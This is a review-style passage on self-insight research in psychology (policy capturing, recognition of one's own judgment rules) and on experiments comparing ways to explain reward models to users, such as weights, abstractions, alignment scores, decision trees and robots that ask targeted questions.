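Decades ago, in research unrelated to AI, psychologists began testing whether people could recognize their own judgment rules. They fitted a formula to each person's judgments, showed the person its weights among those fitted to other people, and asked them to find their own.

### How policy capturing works

The formulas came from a technique called policy capturing. A person judges many cases, each described by the same few pieces of information. Psychologists call these cues, and they correspond to a reward model's features. A regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce the judgments, and these weights are the person's judgment rule. The person also states how much each cue mattered, often by dividing 100 points among the cues, and the researcher compares the stated weights with those from the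 regression.

Suppose a student rates eight potential roommates from 0 to 100:

| Tidy | Quiet | Shares interests | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 32 |
| no | no | yes | 33 |
| no | yes | no | 43 |
| no | yes | yes | 52 |
| yes | no | no | 58 |
| yes | no | yes | 67 |
| yes | yes | no | 77 |
| yes | yes | yes | 78 |

Every combination appears once, so the regression amounts to comparing averages. Tidy roommates average 70 points and untidy ones 40, so tidiness adds 30 points. Quietness likewise adds 15 and shared interests add 5. The recovered weights, scaled to total 100, are 60 for tidiness, 30 for quietness and 10 for shared interests.

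When the researcher asks what mattered, the student gives tidiness 40 points, quietness 25 and shared interests 35. The correlation between these stated weights and the recovered weights is 0.43, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The two sets of weights favor different roommates when one is tidy and noisy with different interests, and the other is untidy and quiet with the same interests as the student. The stated weights favor the untidy roommate by 60 to 40, while the recovered weights favor the tidy one by 60 to 40. The student rated the tidy roommate higher, 58 to 52.

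The recovered weights describe a pattern in the student's ratings but don't show how the student made them. The student might have added up three qualities, or might have looked at tidiness first and adjusted a little for the others.

### Poor agreement between stated and recovered weights

For decades, most researchers concluded from such comparisons that people know their own rules poorly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers who judged stocks on eight cues. The correlation between the weights the brokers stated and those recovered from their judgments was only 0.34. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a paper on how parents choose schools, gives a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 across studies.

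People typically err by spreading their points too evenly, giving too many to minor cues and too few to the one or two that dominate. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a thesis on British family doctors, reviews about twenty such studies. In one, 98% of participants reported using all four available cues, but only 26% did. In another, 89 doctors stated how much weight they gave each cue when assessing arthritis patients. For 49 of them, equal weights would have fitted their judgments better than the stated weights.

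Changing how people state their weights makes little difference. A 1975 study in Harries's review compared seven methods, including dividing points, rating each cue and comparing cues in pairs. With three cues, the stated weights explained 72% to 76% of the variation in people's judgments, nearly as much as the 79% to 83% explained by the weights recovered by regression. The gap was wider with seven cues, where the stated weights explained 49% to 58% and the recovered weights 67% to 76%.

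### Picking one's own rule from an array

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty suspected that people knew more about their own judgment rules than they could express in numbers. In 1989 they had 40 accounting students rate job offers described by 19 cues. The students' stated weights matched the weights recovered from their job ratings about as poorly as usual, with average correlations of 0.20 for weights stated before the task and 0.44 for weights stated afterward. Reilly and Doherty then showed the students everyone's recovered rules and asked them to find their own. Far more students did so than would be expected from guessing, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight".

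Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, repeated the test with 77 students who judged potential roommates described by either 6 or 12 attributes. For some students the attributes varied independently, and for others they were correlated as they are in real life. Two weeks later the students tried to pick out their recovered rule from among other students' recovered rules, and then their stated rule from among other students' stated rules. They again did much better than chance.

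Recognition was best among students who saw twelve independent attributes, although they were not the best at stating their weights. They scored 0.69 on Harries's index of agreement between stated and recovered weights, while students who saw twelve correlated attributes scored 0.92. But the students who saw independent attributes disagreed with one another more, with an average correlation of 0.41 between two students' judgments, compared with 0.58 in the correlated group. A person's own rule is easier to pick out when the other rules shown with it look different.

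In the roommate example, whether a student picks their own rule can depend on the foils, even when the student's self-knowledge stays the same. Suppose the student who stated 40, 25 and 35 sees three recovered rules: their own (60, 30, 10), one from a student who cares mostly about shared interests (10, 20, 70) and one from a student who cares mostly about quiet (20, 70, 10). They pick their own because it is the closest to what they stated, even though they greatly overestimated how much weight they give shared interests. If one of the other students' rules were (45, 25, 30), they would pick that one instead.

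Reilly and Doherty checked whether this sort of match could explain their results. They counted how often a student's own recovered rule was among the two closest to the student's stated rule. This happened more often than chance only with twelve independent attributes. Students given twelve correlated attributes still recognized their rules well, which suggests that they knew something about their judgments that was missing from their stated weights.

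In three of the four groups, students found their stated rules more easily than their recovered ones. Memory probably helped, since some students recalled specific numbers they had assigned, such as 2.5 points for one attribute.

### Family doctors, ten months later

Harries ran a harder version with 32 family doctors. The doctors had rated how likely they were to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They had also judged whether to prescribe preventive drugs for migraine. About ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts of weights, their own and eleven from randomly chosen colleagues, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart 25% of the time.

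| Charts | Own chart among the three picks | Own chart ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs, recovered rule | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Cholesterol drugs, stated rule | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Migraine drugs, recovered rule | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Migraine drugs, stated rule | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Expected from guessing | 7.5 of 30 | 2.5 of 30 |

All four hit rates for the three picks were above chance, though only slightly for migraine drugs. If the doctors who couldn't recognize their recovered rule guessed, sometimes including their own chart by luck, then about 42% recognized their rule for cholesterol drugs and 20% recognized the one for migraine drugs. Doctors had no way to answer that none of the charts was theirs, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

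Harries and colleagues published the experiment in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). Its abstract emphasizes that the doctors were no better at identifying their stated rules than the rules recovered by regression. Doctors with a clear picture of their own rule, even a mistaken one, should have found the chart of their stated rule easier to identify than the chart of their recovered rule. But the stated rules resembled one another more than the recovered rules did, at least for cholesterol drugs, which would make a stated rule harder to pick out. Because of the delay and the bar charts, the doctors were unlikely to be recalling exact numbers, as some of Reilly and Doherty's students had.

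Two details in Harries's thesis make the success harder to interpret. Doctors who found their recovered rule were not reliably better at stating it. For cholesterol drugs, the average correlation between stated and recovered weights was 0.68 for doctors who found their chart and 0.63 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Also, doctors who found their stated rule had rules that were more similar to the foils than the rules of doctors who didn't find theirs. Harries suggests that doctors may have picked charts that looked like accepted medical practice. A doctor who had stated the textbook rule ten months earlier would then pick the right chart without remembering that rule or knowing anything about their own prescribing.

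Newell and Shanks draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same results. They consider recognition a more sensitive test than asking people to state their weights from memory, and point out that genuine experts recognized their own rules more often than chance after ten months. The hit rates fit both interpretations. Distinguishing between them would require foils that look as respectable as the doctor's own rule but differ from it where the doctor departs from the textbook.

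### What the doctors looked at and what they used

Doctors may know which information they paid attention to even if they don't know how much weight they gave it. Harries tested this with 30 of the doctors. A computer screen hid thirteen cues about each patient. The doctor pressed a button to reveal each cue, and the computer recorded which ones the doctor looked at. A typical doctor looked at about six cues per patient, but only about four cues had a measurable influence on the doctor's decisions.

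Harries compared these records with the importance ratings the doctors gave in the earlier study. Across the 19 doctors whose rules had stayed stable and could be modeled, the ratings matched how often the doctor looked at each cue (a correlation of 0.65) more closely than how much the cue affected the decision (0.46).

The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors because their ratings came from the earlier task and the weights from the later one. When Harries compared ratings and weights from the same task, the correlation rose to 0.55. The count of button presses, which recorded what doctors looked at, correlated at 0.59 with the weights, so the ratings predicted the doctors' decisions about as well. The result does not prove that doctors based their ratings on what they had looked at. They may have looked at certain cues, and rated them as important, because they believed a good doctor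 should consider them.

Someone inspecting a reward model could mistake what they pay attention to for what affects their choices. A person who always checks whether a chatbot's answer cites sources may expect the model to give citations a large weight, even if citations never changed which answer they picked. They might then reject an accurate model, or approve one that gives citations far more weight than citations had in their choices.

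### Errors in the recovered rule

All of these comparisons assume the recovered rule is correct and grade the person's statement against it. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that the rule and the statement are both attempts to reconstruct the same hidden process. The statistician works from the judgments and the person works from memory. Either can get it wrong, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which of them did.

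Rakow took a formula that used seven cues to predict whether applicants would get a university place, and analyzed its predictions with the same kind of regression that researchers use on people's judgments. The regression detected only five of the seven cues. Someone who used this formula and correctly reported using seven cues would seem to have overstated the number. So when people claim to use more cues than a regression finds, the regression may have missed some cues that did influence their judgments.

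The regression can also have the wrong form, because it normally assumes that a person adds up the same weighted cues in every case. Harries and colleagues give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, since they usually occur together in real patients. If an experimenter invents patients who have only one of the two, the doctor may rely on weight in some cases and on blood pressure in others. The regression then gives each a moderate weight, although the doctor would truthfully call both very important. Knox and colleagues raise a similar objection to summed reward.

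Studies often measure people's self-reports poorly as well. Newell and Shanks note that people usually state their weights once, after a hundred or more judgments, while the regression uses every judgment. In a 2006 study, people rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction, and the ratings closely matched the recovered weights. In another study, rules taken from structured interviews predicted the judgments of 12 of 19 flight instructors better than regression weights did. Sher and Winkielman (2014), in *What we (don't) know about what we know*, add that researchers who hope to demonstrate unconscious influences have an incentive to use weak tests of awareness. Sher and Winkielman still expect some real gaps in self-knowledge, because they think the mental processes that produce reports have access to only part of what drives behavior.

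Rakow's objection weakens the case for poor self-knowledge but does not overturn it. For nearly every student in both of Reilly and Doherty's studies, the recovered weights were better than the stated weights at predicting judgments not used to fit the regression. A regression that only fit noise would not have this advantage. Harries also tested whether a poor choice of formula could explain the doctors' overrated cues and concluded that it could not.

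### Better agreement in recent studies

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, addressed part of Rakow's objection by allowing for people choosing in different ways. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies, each described by nine attributes. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices. One was a weighted sum of the attributes, with graded weights, and the others represented shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or counting every relevant attribute equally. The weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed for everyone, best described only 40% of participants.

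Participants then reported their weights and whether they had used each shortcut. The average correlation between reported and recovered weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 in a study with movies, where participants had to watch the trailer of a movie they had picked. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half of those participants had used a single attribute and only needed to name it. Excluding participants who used a single attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each one, compared with 17% expected by chance.

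These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

Participants could still have reported their weights accurately by inferring them from the 100 choices they had just made. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for describing the participant's weights accurately. The strangers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. Participants evidently knew something about their own choices that an observer with the same record did not. This may have been direct awareness of how they chose, or knowledge of their tastes from elsewhere in their lives. Either would be useful in checking a reward model, because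 an engineer usually has only the record of choices.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No measure the researchers tested reliably predicted who would be accurate, including scores on questionnaires about self-insight and experience with renting homes or watching movies. A developer who wanted to consult only users with good self-knowledge therefore could not use these measures to identify them.

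The conditions made it easier for participants to recognize their own rules. They saw the attributes in a labeled table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues expect that influences may be harder to notice when the attributes aren't listed. Someone comparing two chatbot answers sees only the text and may never think of length or politeness as factors in their choice.

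### From judgment rules to reward models

The coffee robot's owner is in nearly the same position as Reilly and Doherty's students. The reward model has three named features, the owner made the choices recently, and a neighbor's model can serve as the alternative. The experiments give good reason to expect the owner to pick their own model more often than chance, at least if the neighbor wants something noticeably different. They are also a reason to test recognition as well as ask for weights, since people can recognize their own model even when the weights they state are inaccurate. Movva and colleagues extracted 32 features from human feedback, more than any of these experiments used, but about four are active in a given pair of answers, so people might be able to recognize their preferences a few features at a time.

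The psychologists chose the cues in advance and made sure that each one varied, usually independently of the others, so every bar on a doctor's chart rested on evidence from that doctor's decisions, unlike the laptop's weight of zero. Developers often lack this advantage. In SARM, the reward model with 65,536 dictionary features, nobody chose the features, and their labels are not always accurate.

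Optimization makes small errors in the weights more serious. The bars on the doctors' charts showed standardized weights, which depend on how much a cue varied among the cases as well as on its effect per unit. A short bar means that the cue made little difference to the doctor's judgments of those particular patients. Suppose a chatbot's reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points per word, and the answers in the feedback differ by about 50 words. Length then contributes half a point to a typical comparison, and a user looking at a chart would reasonably treat it as minor. If training teaches the chatbot to write 1,000 extra words, length adds 10 points, and a long wrong answer scores 7 points more than a short correct one. The user could have recognized the chart as a fair summary of their choices without being able to foresee this behavior from it.

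The doctors also never had to say whether anyone should act on their rules. Some declined to prescribe cholesterol drugs to smokers because they hoped to persuade them to quit. A bar chart would show this as a negative weight on smoking. A doctor might correctly recognize the chart as their own, but object to a system that withheld the drug from every smoker and never mentioned quitting.

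## Experiments on how a reward is explained

The psychologists showed people their judgment rules as numbers or bar charts. A developer can also present a reward model as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a few grouped features or examples of the behavior it leads to. A user may notice an error in one format but miss it in another. Researchers usually compare formats using assigned rewards, which participants only have to understand. Users must also understand a reward before they can judge whether it matches what they want.

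### Weights, examples and abstractions

Sanneman and Shah sort explanations of rewards by the information they contain. Some list features and weights, such as "+1 for speed, −2 for spilling". Others show behavior, such as a robot's best routes from several starting points, and people have to infer the reward from it.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested a broad range of formats for explaining a reward. As the number of features in the reward grew, participants understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward worked whether there were few features or many, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. The next best format was an abstraction, which groups related features under one heading. When the reward had many features, participants reported a lower workload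 with abstractions and rated them more favorably.

Suppose the coffee robot's table holds a phone and a stack of papers as well as the laptop. An abstraction could replace their three weights with the single line "avoids things that coffee would ruin". The owner would have less to read, but the line can hide an important error. If the phone and the papers have weights of −10 and the laptop has a weight of 0, the line still looks right, and the owner can't see that the laptop's weight is wrong.

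Someone has to decide which features belong together. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, let a program do it. The program looks for the grouping that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the features, Y is the reward and Z is the groups. The first term is how many bits of information the groups provide about the reward. The second is how many bits they provide about the features, which measures the groups' complexity. A larger β penalizes detail more, so it produces fewer, broader groups.

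For example, a floor might have eight equally common kinds of tile, worth −10, −9, −1, 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10 points. An explanation that distinguishes all eight carries 3 bits and leaves no error. If the program sorts them into bad (−10, −9), neutral (−1, 0, 0, 1) and good (9, 10), the explanation carries 1.5 bits, and a reader who knows each group's average value will be off by half a point on average. If all the tiles are in one group, the explanation carries no information, and the average error rises to 5 points.

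Sanneman, Tucker and Shah tested such groupings on people in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting colored samples. In both tasks, people had a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and knew less about the features and their weights when the explanations had larger errors. People also knew less about the best behavior when errors were larger in the grid task, but not in the color task, where the pictures of the groups were more complicated.

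This method measures error as an average, which could be a problem for safety. Suppose a ninth kind of tile is worth −10 but makes up only one in a thousand tiles. Putting it in the neutral group adds about 0.01 points to the average error, so a program that favors simplicity would probably group it there. A reader would see a short, nearly accurate explanation that omits the rare tile to avoid.

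In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find out whether different tests of reward understanding measure the same thing. The tests fell into two groups. One group measures feature alignment, which is how closely a person's features and weights resemble the agent's. The other measures policy alignment. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and policy alignment is how closely the behavior the person considers best resembles the agent's. This split is consistent with Wilde and Alonso-Mora's finding that weights can nearly match while the behavior differs.

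More kinds of information don't always help either. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people study an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. But that group also had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than the other groups did.

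### Can non-experts work with rewards at all?

Engineers often assume that ordinary users find reward functions too technical and goals easier to state. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan tested this assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025) with 30 people, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot that moved a suitcase, a robot that stacked blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table that gave points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

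Half the participants watched a video of a robot or car and then wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behavior. A program worked out the best behavior under each reward and compared it with the video. Participants wrote a correct reward in 47% of cases and a correct goal in only 18%. They often listed facts that were true for only part of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. A reward can give points for such intermediate steps, but a goal that includes them may be impossible to reach.

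Part of this advantage came from how the task was presented. When Rani and colleagues reran the experiment with five people and marked in the video which facts became false, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In another version, fifteen people gave points for facts alone, without actions, and got 67% right with either method.

The other half of the original participants did the reverse, reading a goal or a reward and picking the matching behavior from three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, where guessing would give 33%. Still, most people in both halves said goals were easier. Writing a reward took longer than writing a goal (149 seconds on average versus 82), and participants rated it as more work (12.7 versus 9.4 out of 20). Reading a reward was not significantly slower or more tiring than reading a goal.

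These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to show users a reward, but Rani and colleagues call them preliminary because each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and no outcome depended on chance. Some correct answers also had a gap like the coffee robot's. About 9% of all the rewards made the behavior in the video optimal but made some other behavior equally good, so a system trained on them could have done something the participant never saw.

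### A score for agreement with a person's ranking

Reading a reward becomes much harder when two plausible rewards lead to different behavior. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed adding a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, that measures how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of trajectories. Someone first ranks a set of trajectories. A program ranks the same set by total reward and then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

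score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In an example from the paper, a car gets 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is risky driving, which ends safely nine times in ten and in a crash one time in ten, so it earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points.

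| Option | Average reward | Rank by reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives, but crashes one time in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The reward ranks five of them the same way the person does, but it puts the risky car ahead of the parked one. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 points would reverse the order of those two cars and bring the score to 1.

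The score counts every pair equally, however much it matters. It would also be 0.67 if the reward had swapped two safe drives that the person could barely tell apart. Here the one disagreement is about whether a car that crashes on every tenth trip should be on the road, and with this reward, a system that can't drive any better would choose to drive.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change the score, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. The coffee robot's shaped reward would therefore get the same score as the original, even though its numbers look odd. But the score can't reveal an error that doesn't affect the ranked trajectories. The misfit coffee model matches the owner's choices in all forty comparisons, so it would score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ as much as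 possible, for instance by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. This would reveal the coffee model's error about the laptop only if the laptop were back on the table in some of those trajectories.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning tried the score in a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as much of the time as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

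A reward for this game can look sensible and still fail. Suppose it gives 1 point for each step without thirst and 0.05 for each step without hunger. This reward is highest, as it should be, when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. But an agent that stays by the water and never eats will earn more than one that goes back and forth between water and food, because every trip to the food risks several thirsty steps on the way back for a small bonus.

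Participants saw two rewards at a time and picked the one that better matched an expert's preferences. In every condition, they could look at the expert's ranking of twelve trajectories and watch the clips. When they had only the ranking, the clips and the rewards themselves, they picked the reward that led to better behavior 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than random choice. One participant called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

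Participants were right 93% of the time with the score added, and 95% of the time with the score and a plot of the two rankings. Their workload ratings fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to finish faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time did not include ranking the trajectories.

The score probably helped so much because it nearly gave participants the answer. The "expert" was a program that ranked trajectories by time without hunger, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher score without understanding either one. The score is therefore useful for selecting rewards, but the 65% better reflects what people can see in a reward without help. The 65% is also far below the 91% in Rani and colleagues' prediction task, even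 though these participants had more training. The comparison isn't exact, but choosing between two rewards that both look reasonable seems harder than following the consequences of one simple reward.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another eleven practitioners wrote a reward instead of choosing one. They tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. Participants watched fifteen pairs of clips that a human expert had already compared. Each time they changed a weight, all eleven saw each clip's new total reward and could check whether the expert's choice in each pair had the higher total. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

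The researchers then trained landers on the finished rewards. Those trained on rewards from the group with the score reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group, a statistically significant difference. The group with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. But with so few people, one person can change the result. The average and standard error for the five practitioners without the score (both 0.20) imply that one of them wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did.

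Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. They had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, so an ordinary user who senses that something is wrong with a reward model is unlikely to fix it by changing the weights.

### The format people like and the format that helps them predict

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of explaining how a simulated car behaves on a highway. They assigned each of 231 online participants a decision tree, a description in ordinary text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short computer program. Participants first watched the car and predicted its next moves in four clips, choosing from five options each time. They then made predictions for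 the same clips with the explanation in front of them.

People who had the tree got about one more of the four questions right than people who had either kind of text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Someone choosing a format by user ratings would therefore have picked one that left people less able to say what the car would do.

Trees did better overall, but participants with little experience of computer science had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), a later analysis of the same 231 people, reports the same pattern. Most users of AI systems are not programmers, so text may suit them better.

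People also don't reliably choose the explanation format that works best for them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants tried explanations in words, decision trees and maps that highlighted important features. They preferred words and worked faster with them than with trees, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with trees. Participants who favored a format did not perform best with it.

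Tambwekar and colleagues explained the car's behavior, not a reward, using a tree that listed which action the car takes in each situation. A reader can follow such a tree to the correct lane change without learning whether the car changes lanes to save time or to avoid a crash, and the reason matters when the car meets a situation the tree didn't cover. A tree that explains a reward, like the one Kalra and Brown fitted for CartPole, has scores at its end points instead of actions, so a reader must also work out which behavior would collect the highest total. The gap between liking an explanation and predicting correctly from it could be larger or smaller for rewards than for behavior, and this study can't show which.

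### Explanations that ask for a correction

An explanation can also point people to what the model has not learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues built a program that looks for features a person's demonstrations teach poorly. It assumes that people hold a feature fairly steady when they pay attention to it and let it vary when they don't. For example, if a cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies a lot, the program flags that distance. The robot then says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

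This would probably not have caught the error in the simplified coffee example. The laptop was in another room for all forty comparisons, so the laptop feature never varied, and the program would likely treat that as careful control.

The researchers tested the robot's message on twelve people who guided a real robot arm by hand. They assigned everyone four objectives, including keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. Each participant tried all three conditions on two tasks. The researchers had decided in advance which feature would be poorly taught, and the message always named that feature.

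Watching the robot did not reliably show people what it had got wrong. After watching it, participants said in nine of the 24 tasks that they had emphasized only features other than the poorly taught one, compared with four tasks when they had no guidance and one when the robot had named the feature. These participants knew all four objectives and had just seen the faulty behavior. An owner who had never put the laptop preference into words would presumably find the error even harder to identify.

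To measure the benefit, Merker and colleagues fitted new rewards to the demonstrations and checked the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the behavior each reward ranked highest. Naming the feature improved this value by 0.021, a small but statistically clear gain. The value fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

Most of the improvement came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations after the explanation. Once the robot had named the laptop, the program could assume that the person was thinking about it, and gave that feature more influence in the new demonstrations. When the researchers removed this adjustment, the improvement of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, as if people's focus were always known, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

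Participants reported about the same workload in every condition, perhaps because they had to move the same heavy arm through the same motion each time. Five liked the named feature best, five preferred to watch the robot, and two wanted no guidance. Some of those who preferred to watch said it gave them a concrete path to repair, although watching had not improved the learned reward.

### Better questions instead of more demonstrations

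In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with pairwise choices, which take less physical effort. They also changed the robot's starting assumptions. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it seemed to learn about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then shows the user the pair of routes for which the user's choice should reduce its uncertainty the most. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, it tends to show routes that differ in them. For example, the coffee robot would discard the zero weight it had learned for the laptop and ask about routes at different distances from the laptop.

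In simulations, this starting point improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that treats the original demonstrations as reliable. The robot did worse at first when it wrongly marked a well-taught feature as poorly taught, because it discarded correct information.

Twelve new participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, which varied whether the robot used the improved starting point and whether it named the feature to focus on. Both changes led to significantly better rewards, and they worked better together than expected from their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer and lowered the reported workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not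 clearly prefer having the feature named.

In the simulations, the learned reward sometimes improved quickly and then got worse when the simulated person focused only on the named feature. Ten questions may be too few to show this decline. The answers showed that the laptop mattered, but not how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. As the laptop's weight grew, the other weights shrank, because the method limits the combined size of all the weights. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the instruction to include other features, but they have not tested this with people.

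Answering questions was much less physically demanding than moving the arm, at 3.8 points compared with 31.7 in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 compared with 24.2, was not statistically significant.

In both studies, the experimenters supplied the preferences and the list of poorly taught features. The results therefore show that people can answer a well-chosen question about a reward, but not whether a robot can find the right question to ask a real owner. Participants also never saw the finished reward or had to approve it, so the studies don't show whether people would have noticed the remaining errors.

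### Formats compared

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects in this table can't be compared across rows.

| Format | What researchers measured | What helped | Cost in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full features and weights | Understanding of an assigned reward | Worked with few or many features | Higher workload |
| Abstractions | Understanding of an assigned reward | Best format after direct information | Lower workload when there were many features |
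| Table of points for facts and actions | Picking the matching video | 91% correct, about the same as with goals | Slower than goals to write, but not significantly slower to read |
| Alignment score added to the reward | Picking the better of two rewards | 93% correct, up from 65% | Lower workload, but someone must first rank trajectories |
| Decision tree of behavior | Predicting a car's next moves | About one more correct answer in four than with text | Rated less useful than simplified text |
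| Named feature, then demonstrations | Quality of the corrected reward | Small gain, mostly from how the program used the demonstrations | No clear change in workload |
| Named feature, then pairwise choices | Quality of the corrected reward | Clear gain, larger with better-chosen questions | Lower workload |

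## Experiments in which people judge the behavior a reward produces

Instead of explaining a reward, a developer can show people what a system does when it follows that reward. Viewers only need to say whether they like the behavior, without understanding features or weights. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, point out that people might not know what they want until they see it. Earlier research had found that people think they want a self-driving car to drive the way they do, but prefer a more defensive one.

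People who watch behavior also don't have to worry about reward differences that don't affect it. An owner who only watched the coffee robot, for instance, would have no reason to object to the shaped reward.

Demonstrations can hide a reward's flaws because each one covers only one situation. Someone who watched the CartPole controllers start near the center of the track would have seen a balanced pole and no sign of the missing limit. If a robot misbehaves in one of every fifty situations, ten randomly chosen demonstrations have only an 18% chance of including a failure, and raising that chance to 90% takes 114 demonstrations. Designers have the same problem. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, note that designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the behavior looks right, which guarantees good behavior only in the training environment.

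### Choosing the better of two learned rewards

Robotics researchers often compare two ways of learning a reward by showing people behavior optimized for each learned reward. In the study by Basu and colleagues, ten students with at least a year of driving experience watched pairs of simulated drives. For twenty pairs, each student only picked the drive they preferred. For another twenty, they also said which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference. A program fitted a separate reward to each set of answers.

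In each of ten test situations, the students then compared the best drive under one reward with the best drive under the other. They chose the drive produced by the reward learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. They also rated every drive on four statements, including "I would like to ride in the car using trajectory X", and gave that reward's drives significantly higher ratings on all four.

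Naming a feature may help the person as well as the program. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently people picked the drive with the higher score. Their estimates imply that when two drives' scores differ by half a point, people pick the higher-scoring one about 69% of the time if they only compare the drives, and 94% of the time if they also name a feature. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because the program that asked about features chose drives that differed in only a few ways.

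Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared two ways of choosing which drives to show. An older method, volume removal, looks for questions whose answers should rule out as many candidate weights as possible. The paper proves that this method has an absurd best solution, which is to show the same trajectory twice. The alternative is to maximize information gain:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

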